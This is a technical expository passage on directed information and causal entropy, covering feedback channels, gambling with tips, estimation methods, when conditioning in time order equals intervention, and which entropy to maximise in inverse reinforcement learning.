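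Without feedback, mutual and directed information are equal, and for a large class of channels with memory the capacity is the limit of the same expression with the maximum taken over P(X). These distributions are policies that ignore the outputs. They are also available with feedback, so feeding back an exact copy of the outputs can never reduce capacity. Feedback does not always increase capacity either, even in a channel with memory. Tsur and colleagues mention certain channels whose state is the previous output and whose capacity is the same with feedback as without it.

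For a block of fixed length, any local maximum of directed information is a global one, because the allowed tables for P(X||Y delayed) form a polyhedron and directed information is concave in their entries. The maximisation is still difficult because the table grows exponentially with the length of the block, and the formula requires a limit over ever longer blocks.

### The conservation law

On the dead line, mutual information was n − 1 bits and the directed information from inputs to outputs was zero. The missing bits went the other way, from the outputs to the sender's later inputs. Massey and Massey (2005), in *Conservation of mutual and directed information*, made this into a general law, which Marko had been the first to discuss:

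I(X;Y) = I(X→Y) + I(Y delayed → X).

The proof needs only the chain rule for causal entropy. Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the chain rule splits the joint entropy into H(Y||X) + H(X||Y delayed). Substituting and regrouping gives

I(X;Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y||X)] + [H(X) − H(X||Y delayed)],

and the two brackets are the two directed informations.

The earlier two-step example has information going both ways. The first action is a fair coin flip, the state copies it nine times in ten, and the second action copies the state. We calculate each part as follows:

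- From states to actions, the directed information is H(A) − H(A||S). The two actions have a joint entropy of 1.469 bits and a causal entropy of 1 bit, which leaves 0.469 bits. This is what the state adds to a prediction of the second action by someone who already knows the first.
- From actions to states, it is H(S) − H(S||A delayed), or 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This is what the coin flip tells about the state that follows.

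The total is 1 bit. The mutual information is also 1 bit, because the state is a fair coin on its own and the second action reveals it completely. The mutual information would be the same if the whole bit had gone in one direction.

Only one of the two terms has a lag, for the same reason that only one factor of the joint distribution has one. If neither term had a lag, the sum would count the dependence between symbols of the same step twice. If data recorded at fixed intervals don't show which symbol of a pair came first, the analyst can delay both sequences and report the dependence within each step as a third, undirected term. Transfer entropy, a measure popular in physics and neuroscience, also leaves out the current symbol, and in practice it uses only a fixed number of past steps.

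The same quantities tell the three drivers apart. Each of them has 0.049 bits of directed information from actions to states, because all three choose their routes with the same probabilities and the routes affect traffic in the same way. From states to actions, the driver who ignores traffic has zero, while the driver who avoids jams and the one who stays in them each have 0.520 bits. Rearranging the definition gives

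H(A||S) = H(A) − I(S→A).

A policy with high causal entropy therefore has actions that vary widely but depend little on the states. The driver who ignores traffic has the highest action entropy, 2 bits compared with 1.971 for the others, and the least dependence on the states. In problems with other constraints, making the actions more varied may also make them depend more on the states. If both quantities rise by one bit, causal entropy stays the same.

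### What a bit of directed information is worth

Directed information also measures the value of advice that arrives one piece at a time. Tsur and colleagues describe a result by Permuter, Kim and Weissman about a gambler who bets on a horse race every day and gets a tip before each race.

The gambler stakes all her money on every race, dividing it among the horses. Her wealth is then multiplied by the share she put on the winner, times the payout on that horse. Over many races the growth rate of her wealth depends on the average logarithm of this product. To maximise it, she should give each horse a share equal to its probability of winning, given what she knows. The average log of the winning share is then minus the uncertainty about the winner. Over n races this adds up to −H(W||T), where W is the sequence of winners and T the sequence of tips. Without tips it is −H(W). The payouts contribute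 the same amount in both cases, so the tips raise the expected log of her final wealth by

H(W) − H(W||T) = I(T→W).

Dividing by n gives the gain per race. If the races are independent and each tip concerns only its own race, this reduces to John Kelly's 1956 result, in which the gain is the mutual information between a tip and a winner.

Suppose two evenly matched horses race every day at a payout of two for one. Without tips, the gambler can only break even. With a tip that is right nine times in ten, she puts 90% of her money on the recommended horse. The gain is 0.531 bits per race, so her wealth grows by a typical factor of 2^0.531, or about 1.45, each day.

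Instead of tips, the gambler might get a daily sheet that prints the previous day's winner. This is equivalent to the dead line example, with the sheets as inputs and the winners as outputs. Over n days the sheets and the winners share n − 1 bits of mutual information, but the sheets are useless for betting. If each sheet printed the next day's winner, the mutual information would be the same, but the gambler could double her money every day after the first. The directed information from sheets to winners is zero in the first case and n − 1 bits in the second.

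For investments in general, where several stocks may rise on the same day, the directed information rate is only an upper bound on the extra growth. Equality holds for horse races because only the bet on the winning horse pays, and the money bet on the others is lost.

The same difference of entropies appears in data compression, which Permuter, Kim and Weissman also studied. Someone wants to send the list of winners to a friend who receives the same tips, each one before the corresponding result. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a result that had probability p given everything both of them knew. The average message length is then H(W||T). Without tips it would be H(W), so the tips again make a difference of I(T→W). With tips that are right nine times in ten, the list takes 0.469 bits per race instead of 1. These are averages for coding long lists, and a code that had to finish each result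 before starting the next would still need at least one bit per race, because it can't send a fraction of a bit.

The sender must also know the tips, or she could not choose the code her friend expects. Tsur and colleagues report a corresponding theorem for data sources where the sender has the side information and the receiver gets it step by step.

### Estimating directed information from data

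All these calculations began with known probabilities. An analyst with only a record of two sequences has to estimate them, and the simplest way is to count how often each combination occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. This plug-in method works when there are few symbols and a short, known memory. Tsur and colleagues estimate that the amount of data required grows as the number of symbols to the power 2ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the memory in steps. For binary sequences, this power is 128 with a memory of three steps and about 2.1 million with ten.

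| Method | Best suited to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in frequencies | Few symbols and a short, known memory | Data needs grow exponentially with memory |
| Context-tree weighting | Discrete data with a finite but unknown memory | Scales badly with the number of symbols and the memory |
| Parametric models | Simple data from a known family of distributions | Errors if the family is wrong |
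| Nearest neighbours | Continuous data with few dimensions | Error grows quickly with dimension |
| Neural networks | Many dimensions and an unknown distribution | Heavy computation and tuning |

Context-tree weighting combines predictions based on shorter and longer histories, so the analyst has to set only a maximum memory. The error of its simplest version shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, where n is the length of the record, and no method can do better than 1/√n in general. That version subtracts one estimated entropy from another, so its estimate can be negative even though the true directed information never is. Other versions avoid this by averaging Kullback-Leibler divergences.

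The neural method trains two networks. One measures how far the next output is from uniformly random, given the past of both sequences, and the other does the same given only the past outputs. The difference between the two measurements is an estimate of the directed information. This estimate converges to the true value as the record grows, but there is no guarantee of accuracy at any particular length.

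The plug-in estimate is usually positive even when the true value is zero, because chance alone produces some apparent dependence. When the true value is zero, 2n times the estimate, in nats, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so the analyst can test whether the estimate is larger than chance would explain. A significant result shows that one sequence helps to predict the other, which is not by itself evidence of causation.

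The second problem is that one sequence can have a longer memory than the pair. Suppose a heater switches on or off only occasionally and a faulty sensor reports its setting. An analyst who knows the current setting doesn't need earlier readings to predict the current one, but an analyst with only the readings should use many of them, because each helps average out the sensor's errors. The pair of sequences therefore has a memory of one step, while the readings alone have a memory with no fixed limit. Using one step for both will overstate how unpredictable the readings are by themselves, and so overstate how much the heater's setting helps predict them.

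Most of these methods also estimate a long-run rate and assume that the sequences' statistics do not change over time. They suit a year of continuous recordings from nerve cells better than the driver's two choices each morning. For short, repeated episodes, the analyst can count frequencies across episodes and apply the finite sum directly.

### Computing capacity

When the channel is known and the block length is fixed, the sender's best policy can be found with a generalisation of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for memoryless channels. The algorithm alternates between updating two tables, the sender's policy and the receiver's probabilities for the inputs given all the outputs. It updates the policy from the last channel use back to the first, because the value of an early input depends on what the sender will do later. Each round also computes upper and lower bounds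 on the maximum directed information per use, and the algorithm stops when the bounds are close enough.

For many channels, the sender can work out the channel's state from the previous state, the input and the output. Finding the capacity then amounts to solving a Markov decision process, which avoids the growing table. The state of this process is the receiver's set of probabilities for the current state of the channel. Its action is a table of input probabilities, with one row for each state the channel might be in, and its reward is the information gained in one use of the channel. The capacity is the highest average reward. The binary Ising channel can be treated this way because its state is the previous input. In a numerical solution, the process settled into only four sets of probabilities, and this pattern helped researchers find the exact capacity.

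Solving the process on a grid is already difficult for an Ising channel with three symbols. Researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning to find good policies, then looked for patterns in the results that they could turn into proofs. Tsur and colleagues report that this produced an exact formula for the capacity of the Ising channel with up to eight symbols. For larger alphabets, the learned policies give lower bounds on capacity.

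If the channel is unknown, a neural estimator of directed information can be combined with a second network that generates the inputs. Training alternates between improving the estimate and changing the inputs to increase directed information. This requires only samples from the channel, but convergence is guaranteed only to a local optimum, so the result may fall short of the true capacity.

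## When conditioning in time order equals intervening

So far, "causal conditioning" has meant only that no action depends on anything that comes later. The name suggests that P(A||S) gives the probability of the driver's choices if someone set the traffic from outside, but to predict the effect of such an intervention, we also need a model of which variables influence which.

### Causal graphs and do(x)

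A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The parents of a variable X are the variables with arrows into X. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) uses a graph in which the season influences both the rain and a lawn sprinkler, the rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and the wetness makes the pavement slippery.

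Each variable also has a mechanism, a function that computes its value from its parents and a random disturbance. If the disturbances are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over all variables.

An intervention, do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside, which cuts its dependence on its usual causes. All other mechanisms stay as they were. The factor for X therefore drops out of the product, leaving

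P(all other variables | do(x)) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

where the product runs over the variables other than X, and X has the value x wherever it appears as a parent. This formula is the truncated factorisation. Intervening on several variables removes all of their factors.

Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain. Turning the sprinkler on supports neither inference, because it removes the factor linking the sprinkler to the season. In both cases, the person can expect the pavement to be wet.

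### The equivalence

Suppose that the list s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on puts causes before effects, and that it contains every variable that influences two or more of the others. Then P(A||S) = P(A|do(S)). The proof has three steps:

1. All the parents of an action come before it in the list. Since no common cause is missing, the disturbances are independent, and once we know an action's parents, the other earlier variables tell us nothing more about it. Hence P(aₜ | parents of aₜ) = P(aₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁).
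2. Setting all the states removes their factors from the joint distribution. Only the product of the factors P(aₜ | parents of aₜ) remains.
3. By step 1, this product is P(A||S).

Removing the action factors instead gives P(S||A delayed) = P(S|do(A)). Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, states the result for any set of variables that an experimenter might fix. He notes that Tatikonda and Mitter had independently arrived at the same product in their work on channels with feedback.

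An observer who estimates these factors from a record also needs the record to contain every combination the intervention could produce. If the driver has never met a jam after taking the tunnel, the observer cannot estimate from the frequencies in her record what she would do in that situation.

We can check the equivalence on the two-step example, where A₁ is a fair coin flip, S₂ matches it nine times in ten, and A₂ copies S₂. Observing S₂ = 1 raises the probability of A₁ = 1 to 0.9. Setting S₂ to 1 leaves it at 0.5, because the coin has already landed. Causal conditioning agrees with the intervention, since for S₂ = 1, P(A||S) is 0.5 for both (A₁, A₂) = (0, 1) and (A₁, A₂) = (1, 1).

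### A hidden coin

Now suppose that A₁ and S₂ are both set to the result, 0 or 1, of a fair coin flip that nobody records. A₁ is the only recorded variable before S₂, and the two are always equal, so the causally conditioned probability of S₂ = 1 given A₁ = 1 is 1. But if someone intervenes to set A₁ to 1, S₂ still follows the coin, so its probability of being 1 is 0.5.

The conditioning here respects time order, because no probability depends on the future. "Causal" in causal conditioning means only this. To read P(A||S) or P(S||A delayed) as the result of an intervention, we also need the assumption about common causes.

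No amount of data from the record can test that assumption. If A₁ were a fair coin flip and S₂ simply copied it, the record would have exactly the same frequencies, yet setting A₁ to 1 would then make S₂ equal to 1 every time. In Pearl's terms the effect is not identifiable, because two models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities can disagree about it. (The graph here has an arrow from A₁ to S₂ and allows for a hidden common cause.)

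*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) gives smoking as an example. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself were harmless, taking up smoking would not raise anyone's risk of cancer, although smokers would still get it more often than non-smokers.

The same problem arises for a program that imitates an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model fitted to the expert's record gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened, and predicts a prize with certainty whichever box is opened. If the program samples its choice from this model without knowing where the prize is, the model still predicts a prize with certainty, but the actual chance is 1/2.

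Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the program treats its own choice as evidence about the boxes. To fix this, they treat the program's actions as interventions and its observations as ordinary evidence. The program then learns where the prize is from opening a box, not from choosing it. If the program can observe what the expert saw, the problem disappears, because conditioning and intervening give the same predictions.

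The condition in the proof is stricter than necessary. Conditioning in time order still equals intervening when a hidden cause influences only the actions or only the states. In an earlier example, a driver tosses a coin each morning to decide which of two other drivers to imitate. The coin links her route to her choice of street, and nobody records it. P(A||S) is the average of the two drivers' tables, and setting the traffic by hand does not change this average because the traffic does not affect the coin.

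Conditioning in time order no longer equals intervening when a hidden cause influences both an action and a state. If the state comes after the action, as in the hidden-coin example, the dynamics P(S||A) differ from P(S|do(A)), though in that example the policy P(A||S) still equals P(A|do(S)). If the action comes after the state, the policy differs from P(A|do(S)) instead.

Rain could do this to the original driver. Suppose it rains on half of mornings, and the chance of a jam is 5/8 in the rain and 1/8 in dry weather, whichever route she takes. She takes the bridge on 3/4 of rainy mornings and 1/4 of dry ones. She then meets jams on half of her bridge mornings and a quarter of her tunnel mornings, just as before. A learner who always takes the tunnel to avoid jams would predict a jam on 1/4 of mornings but meet one on 3/8.

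| Example | Event and condition | Ordinary conditioning | Causal conditioning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step example | A₁ = 1, given S₂ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden coin | S₂ = 1, given A₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unrecorded rain | Jam, given the tunnel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

### Raginsky's gap between seeing and doing

Raginsky uses directed information to measure how much observing variables differs from intervening on them. If S is a set of variables that an experimenter might fix and T is the rest, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between P(T|S) and P(T|do(S)) is the directed information from T to S.

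The arrow points towards the variables that the experimenter sets because the difference between seeing S and setting it is the information that flowed into S. Seeing S tells us about its causes and effects, but setting it removes the information about its causes. In the two-step example, seeing S₂ gives the coin flip probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while setting S₂ leaves them at 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.531 bits, which is the directed information from actions to states.

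If the gap is zero, an observer can learn the effects of S without an experiment. If the gap is at its maximum, which is the mutual information between S and T, Raginsky concludes that S has no effect on T. This holds if every combination of values has a positive probability, but it can fail otherwise. For example, suppose S₂ always equals A₁, and A₂ still copies S₂. The gap and the mutual information are both 1 bit, yet setting S₂ by hand would completely determine A₂. An observer can't see this effect in the record because A₁ already predicts A₂ perfectly.

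Raginsky also extends the definition to cases where S and T leave out some of the variables in the graph. The resulting value then depends on the graph as well as the record. In the hidden-coin example, seeing A₁ = 1 makes S₂ = 1 certain, but setting A₁ = 1 does not, so the gap is 1 bit. An analyst who has only the record and doesn't know about the coin would calculate a gap of zero.

His version of the back-door criterion concerns when an observer can work out the effect of an intervention from a passive record. The usual method is to adjust for some recorded variables Z:

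P(t|do(s)) = Σ_z P(t|s,z) P(z).

Raginsky requires that S has no influence on Z, and that T contains neither S nor its parents. The formula then holds exactly when the directed information from T to S, given Z, is zero. To see why this is enough, start from

P(t|do(s)) = Σ_z P(t|do(s),z) P(z|do(s)).

Setting S cannot change Z, so P(z|do(s)) equals P(z). Zero directed information means that, once Z is known, observing S = s and setting S = s give the same distribution for T, so we can replace P(t|do(s),z) with P(t|s,z).

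If the driver's log includes the rain, an observer can use this formula to calculate the correct chance of a jam in the tunnel, 1/2 · 5/8 + 1/2 · 1/8 = 3/8. Adjusting for all the direct causes of S always works, but it isn't always necessary. In the sprinkler graph, the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, and it affects the pavement only through them. Pearl shows that an observer with no record of the season can therefore find the sprinkler's effect on the pavement by adjusting for the rain.

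Raginsky describes his paper as mostly expository. His criterion is more useful for understanding adjustment than for carrying it out, because checking that the directed information is zero requires the interventional probabilities that the observer is trying to find. Checking the original back-door criterion requires only the arrows of the graph.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

The economist Clive Granger defined causality in terms of prediction. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y's next value beyond what all the other available information allows. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (Amblard and Michel, 2009) points out that whether X Granger-causes Y depends on which other series the analyst has, and adding one can change the answer.

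Transfer entropy measures the improvement in bits. With a memory of ℓ steps, it is

T(X→Y) = I(Xₜ₋ℓ…Xₜ₋₁ ; Yₜ | Yₜ₋ℓ…Yₜ₋₁).

Amblard and Michel show that directed information splits into the transfer entropy, which uses the whole past of both series, and a term for the dependence between their present values. They also show that for jointly Gaussian series, the measures reduce to errors of linear prediction. The transfer entropy is then half the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without X's past to the error variance with it. If adding X's past halves the error variance, the transfer entropy is half a bit per step.

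Suppose a storm forms at sea on half of all days, independently each day. It reaches one town the next day and a second town the day after. Yesterday's rain gauge reading in the first town perfectly predicts today's rain in the second, so the transfer entropy from the first gauge to the second is 1 bit per day. But pouring water into the first gauge would have no effect on the second gauge. If the prediction also uses a record of the storms at sea, the first gauge's readings no longer improve it.

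*Directed Information Graphs* (2012) treats directed information as a general form of Granger causality and says that it measures "statistical causation". An online research notebook, *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), expresses more doubt about all these measures because they seem to ignore confounding by hidden common causes. It adds that Raginsky's paper weakens this objection. His result handles confounding only if the analyst already has a causal graph that includes the common causes, so the objection still applies to measures computed from the recorded series alone.

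### A causal version of maximum entropy

The order of cause and effect also matters when we use maximum entropy to choose a distribution. For example, suppose a ball rolls through a device with three entrances and three exits. Entrance 1 leads to exit 2 or exit 3, while entrances 2 and 3 lead only to exit 1. If we know nothing else, ordinary maximum entropy gives each of the four possible paths a probability of 1/4, so entrance 1 has a probability of 1/2. The ball then favours entrance 1 because it leads to more exits, which is odd.

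Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, defends a rule that he and two colleagues proposed in 2006, which first maximises the entropy of the cause and then the conditional entropy of the effect given the cause. Under this rule, each entrance has a probability of 1/3, and the two paths through entrance 1 have a probability of 1/6 each.

He also discusses an older puzzle about three people invited to a party. Ann and Bob decide independently whether to go. Carl phones the host first and stays at home if both are coming. This leaves seven possible guest lists. If all seven are equally likely, Ann goes with probability 3/7, and so does Bob, but they both go with probability 1/7 instead of the 9/49 that independence would require. Learning Carl's rule has changed our beliefs about Ann and Bob, even though they know nothing about it. Maximising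 entropy in causal order keeps Ann and Bob independent, each going with probability 1/2.

The rule also applies when the modeller knows averages. Suppose a continuous quantity influences whether a machine switches on, and we know the means, the variances and the correlation between the two. Ordinary maximum entropy makes the quantity's distribution a mixture of two bell curves, one for "on" and one for "off". Maximizing entropy in causal order gives the quantity a single bell curve, and the probability of "on" rises or falls smoothly with the quantity.

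Janzing justifies this by arguing that the cause and the mechanism arise separately. If we learn that only certain pairs of cause and effect can occur, we should split this into a restriction on the cause and a restriction on the mechanism, and otherwise leave both as open as possible. He extends the argument to averages by applying it to long lists of draws, using the same kind of counting as Jaynes.

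This argument applies only if the restriction comes from the mechanism. If all nine pairs of entrance and exit were possible, and an observer told us only that the ball took one of these four paths, then 1/2 would be the right probability for entrance 1. The rule can also fail when the graph has missing arrows. Suppose two variables each equal 1 or −1, have no arrow between them, and must have a product that averages 1. Maximising the entropy of one makes its two values equally likely, and the other must then equal it, which the graph does not allow.

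In an appendix, Janzing compares his rule with the principle of maximum causal entropy in Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (2013). Under their principle, predictions can use only the side information revealed so far, a restriction his rule doesn't have. He finds their justification incomplete, because a modeller who can't yet see a later variable may still know which combinations are possible and could take these into account.

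Suppose that after the ball enters, a switch either leaves the device as it is or lets the ball reach any exit from any entrance. This gives 4 + 9 = 13 possible combinations. Treating them as equally likely gives entrance 1 a probability of 5/13 and the others 4/13 each. Janzing argues that the modeller needs a reason to prefer 1/3 for each entrance, and that the separation of cause and mechanism provides one.

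He describes maximum causal entropy as maximising the entropy of each step in turn, but the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues maximises the sum of the entropies over all steps. The results differ if one agent chooses both the entrance and the exit. Maximising step by step gives each entrance a probability of 1/3 and a total entropy of 1.918 bits. Maximising the sum gives each of the four paths a probability of 1/4 and a total of 2 bits, so entrance 1 again has a probability of 1/2. This looked like a paradox for a ball, but an agent can look ahead and may well prefer an entrance that keeps more exits open. If the exit is instead random with known probabilities, its uncertainty is not part of the causal entropy, and both methods give each entrance 1/3.

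"Causal entropy" also has two unrelated meanings. In some work on causal inference, it is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable after an intervention on another. In the hidden-coin example, this would be 1 bit for S₂ after setting A₁, whereas the causally conditioned entropy is zero. In physics, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed "causal entropic forces" in 2013. These forces push a system towards states that leave many different future paths open.

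### Checking the assumption in practice

In most applications, the dynamics are the factor that has to be interventional. Ziebart and colleagues combine the given dynamics with many candidate policies, most of which the demonstrator never followed, and each combination is a prediction about an intervention. Pearl models such an intervention by replacing the factor for an action with a new conditional distribution and leaving the other factors unchanged, so the dynamics must stay the same when the policy changes.

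Ziebart and colleagues say their principle suits any sequential data in which we can reasonably assume that later side information has no causal influence on earlier variables. This condition rules out influence backwards in time but allows hidden common causes. The example of the driver and the unrecorded rain meets the condition, but the predicted number of jams is still wrong for a learner who always takes the tunnel.

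How the assumption can fail depends on where the dynamics come from. If the observer estimates them from the demonstrations, the main risk is an unrecorded variable that influenced both the actions and the later states. The resulting error appears when a learner follows a different policy, but not when the observer only models the demonstrator, because P(A||S) · P(S||A delayed) reproduces the joint distribution of the recorded states and actions whatever the hidden causes are.

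A simulator or a separate experiment avoids this problem if it represents the effects of actions correctly. Hidden causes in the demonstrations can then show up as averages that no policy can match. In the rain example, the driver takes the bridge on 1/2 of mornings and meets a jam there on 1/4 of all mornings. If the model uses the correct interventional chance of a jam on the bridge, 3/8, a policy that takes the bridge half the time meets a jam there on only 3/16 of all mornings. The observer can't match both averages without adding rain to the model.

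Hidden causes are less of a danger for Chen and Ziebart because they know the policy that controlled their machine. If this policy used only recorded observations, no hidden cause can have influenced both the controls and the machine. One could have if an operator sometimes overrode the controller after looking at a gauge that was not recorded in the log.

The new policy itself can also change the dynamics. A single driver who switches to the tunnel hardly affects the traffic, but a navigation service that sends thousands of drivers there will cause jams that no one could predict from earlier records. Even a perfect estimate of the old dynamics would then be misleading.

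To predict how the driver would react if the city closed a lane and created a jam, an observer needs an interventional policy, so P(A||S) must equal P(A|do(S)). The equality fails if her turns into the side street were caused by something else that tends to accompany jams, such as a police officer directing traffic.

The most direct check is to randomise some of the actions. On some mornings the driver could toss a coin to choose her route, which removes any link between the rain and her choice. The tunnel would be jammed on 3/8 of the mornings when the coin chose it, compared with 1/4 of the tunnel mornings in her ordinary record. After 60 such coin-chosen mornings, the expected difference is twice the standard error, so a few months of coin tosses would probably reveal the problem.

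## Which entropy to maximise when actions change what is seen next

Even when the dynamics are known, a modeller must choose which entropy to maximise. The candidates are the causal entropy, H(A||S), the joint entropy of the actions and states, H(A,S), and the conditional entropy of the actions given the whole sequence of states, H(A|S).

Causal entropy differs from each of the other two by a term that concerns the world and not the agent's choices. For joint entropy, this follows from the chain rule for causal entropy:

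H(A,S) = H(A||S) + H(S||A delayed).

The last term measures the randomness of the environment. Maximising joint entropy credits the agent with this randomness, although the agent controls only how often it reaches situations with random outcomes. Osa and colleagues call this term "bonus entropy" and warn that it favours policies that seek out the most random parts of the environment.

For conditional entropy, we split the joint entropy in two ways:

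H(A||S) + H(S||A delayed) = H(A,S) = H(S) + H(A|S).

Rearranging gives

H(A||S) − H(A|S) = H(S) − H(S||A delayed).

The right-hand side is the directed information from actions to states. Conditioning on future states therefore removes exactly the agent's influence on the world, provided no hidden cause drives both actions and states. In the two-step example, this influence is 0.531 bits.

Maximising H(A|S) thus penalises an agent for effects that reveal its actions. Suppose the agent can press one of four buttons, with no reward for any of them. Buttons 1 and 2 each light a different lamp, while buttons 3 and 4 both light a third. Causal entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when the agent presses each button a quarter of the time. But H(A|S) is then only half a bit, because half the time the lamp reveals which button was pressed. H(A|S) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent presses buttons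 3 and 4 equally often and never presses 1 or 2, which are excluded only because their lamps identify them.

### One gamble, three answers

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one leads with equal probability to a reward of +2 or −2. We measure both reward and entropy in natural-log units. For fixed reward weights, the modeller looks for the policy that maximises the sum of entropy and expected reward. Let q be the probability that the policy takes the risky action.

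Both actions have an expected reward of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, and with causal entropy the sum is the entropy of the choice, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = 0.5, so the model predicts that the agent is equally likely to take either action.

With joint entropy, the risky action also earns the entropy of its outcome, which is ln 2. The modeller maximises

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q ln 2.

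Setting the derivative to zero gives ln[(1 − q)/q] + ln 2 = 0, so q = 2/3 and the risky action is twice as likely as the safe one.

Conditional entropy gives no answer here, because the outcome always reveals the action and H(A|S) is zero for every policy. A conditional random field avoids this problem by treating the states as side information that the actions don't affect, but it then needs the future states to make a prediction. Ziebart and colleagues describe a way round this, which they call the latent CRF model. It gives each possible future a weight of e^reward times its probability, and adds up the weights for each action. (Their general formula uses the probability of the future given only the earlier actions. In their experiment they use the probability given the present action as well, and so does this calculation.)

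The safe action has a weight of e⁰ = 1. The risky action has a weight of

½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.762,

so q = 3.762/4.762 = 0.790. Nearly all of the 3.762 comes from the winning outcome. If we read the weights as probabilities of whole trajectories, the agent wins 98.2% of the time that she gambles, when the real chance is 50%.

The two errors depend on different things, as the probability of the risky action at other stakes shows:

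| Model | Stakes of ±0.2 | Stakes of ±2 | Stakes of ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Joint entropy, dynamics fixed | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Latent CRF | 0.505 | 0.790 | 0.987 |

The error from joint entropy depends only on how random the outcome is, which in turn depends on how finely the modeller describes it. If the record of each gamble also included an irrelevant coin flip, the risky action would have four equally likely outcomes, and its probability would rise to 0.8. Irrelevant coin flips don't affect the latent CRF model, but that model's error grows with the stakes.

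### Luck as a choice

The latent CRF model goes back to the first version of the method. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied maximum entropy to whole trajectories to model how people drive and navigate. This works when the dynamics are deterministic, but *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that when they are random, the distribution with the most entropy over whole paths may not factor into a policy and the given dynamics. In the gamble, this distribution would give the three trajectories weights of 1, e² and e⁻², which don't reflect the fair odds. Multiplying each weight by the probability of its trajectory's transitions restores the odds, but the result still doesn't factor correctly, as the 98.2% shows.

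Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the original derivation for random dynamics heuristic and replace it with one that minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence. This kind of derivation also makes the comparison with causal entropy easier. Suppose we want a distribution over trajectories that has a high expected reward but a small divergence from the trajectories of an agent who chooses every action uniformly at random. The latent CRF model and the maximum causal entropy policy both solve this problem, and differ only in which distributions the search covers. If it covers all distributions over trajectories, the solution weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities times e^reward, as in the latent CRF model. If it covers only distributions that some policy could produce under the real dynamics, the transition probabilities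 cancel inside the divergence. The divergence then equals a constant minus the causal entropy (assuming the same number of actions in every state), so the solution is the maximum causal entropy policy.

In the trajectory model, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, the agent incurs a "log cost" for the outcome she wants. For a transition of probability 1/2, this is ln 2, or 0.693, however much she stands to gain. They illustrate this with a traveller who can reach a goal by a sure route in two steps, or try a shortcut that reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The bad outcome has practically zero weight, because e⁻¹⁰⁰ is so small, so the model favours the shortcut whenever arriving a step sooner is worth more than 0.693. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the example into a diagnostic test for programs that learn from demonstrations,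 since a program that mishandles chance may infer that the reward favours the shortcut.

The latent CRF model could be the better description of a demonstrator who seeks risk. It computes an action's value as the log of the average of e^value over the possible next states, whereas causal entropy uses the plain average. Economists use the log-average to describe risk-seeking gamblers, so the model may predict such a demonstrator's choices well, although its trajectory probabilities would still give the wrong odds of her winning.

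Both versions remain in use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 robotics textbook, teaches the trajectory version and adds the dynamics for random environments. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) maximises causal entropy, despite its title. Readers therefore have to check the formula to see which entropy a method uses.

Causal entropy is sometimes also preferred for computational reasons. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, write that maximising ordinary entropy is non-convex even in Markov decision processes, so a search may stop at a local maximum, while maximising causal entropy can be made convex. This difference seems to depend on which unknowns are chosen. With the dynamics given, trajectory probabilities are linear in the entries of the table for P(A||S), and all three entropies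 are concave in trajectory probabilities. If the unknowns are the per-step probabilities, even the causal problem is not convex in general, as Gleave and Toyer note. The more useful difference is that, in a Markov decision process, causal entropy and joint entropy are sums of terms that each involve only the present state and action, whereas H(A|S) is not.

### The effect on inferred rewards

When an observer infers a reward from choices, the errors change direction. Suppose a demonstrator takes the gamble half the time. The observer knows that she values the outcomes at +2 and −2, and wants to estimate how much she likes or dislikes gambling itself, expressed as a constant added to the reward of the risky action. With causal entropy the estimate is 0. With joint entropy it is −ln 2 = −0.693, because a dislike of gambling has to cancel the bonus for randomness. With the latent CRF model it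 is −ln 3.762 = −1.325. A learner that maximised expected reward using the latent CRF estimate would refuse a gamble between +3 and −1, which is worth 1 on average.

Matching more averages does not always help. The driver in the earlier example takes the tunnel on half of mornings and the side street on half. Given those two averages, maximum causal entropy selects a policy that ignores traffic, with weights of zero on tolls and side streets. Maximum joint entropy selects the same policy, because the average number of tolls fixes how often she takes each route, and so fixes the bonus too. Checking the predictions would therefore not reveal that its weights are different. Traffic has 1 bit of entropy after the bridge and 0.811 bits after the tunnel, so maximum joint entropy offsets the tunnel's smaller bonus by giving tolls a weight of +0.131, as if she slightly enjoyed paying them.

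### The worst-case guarantee

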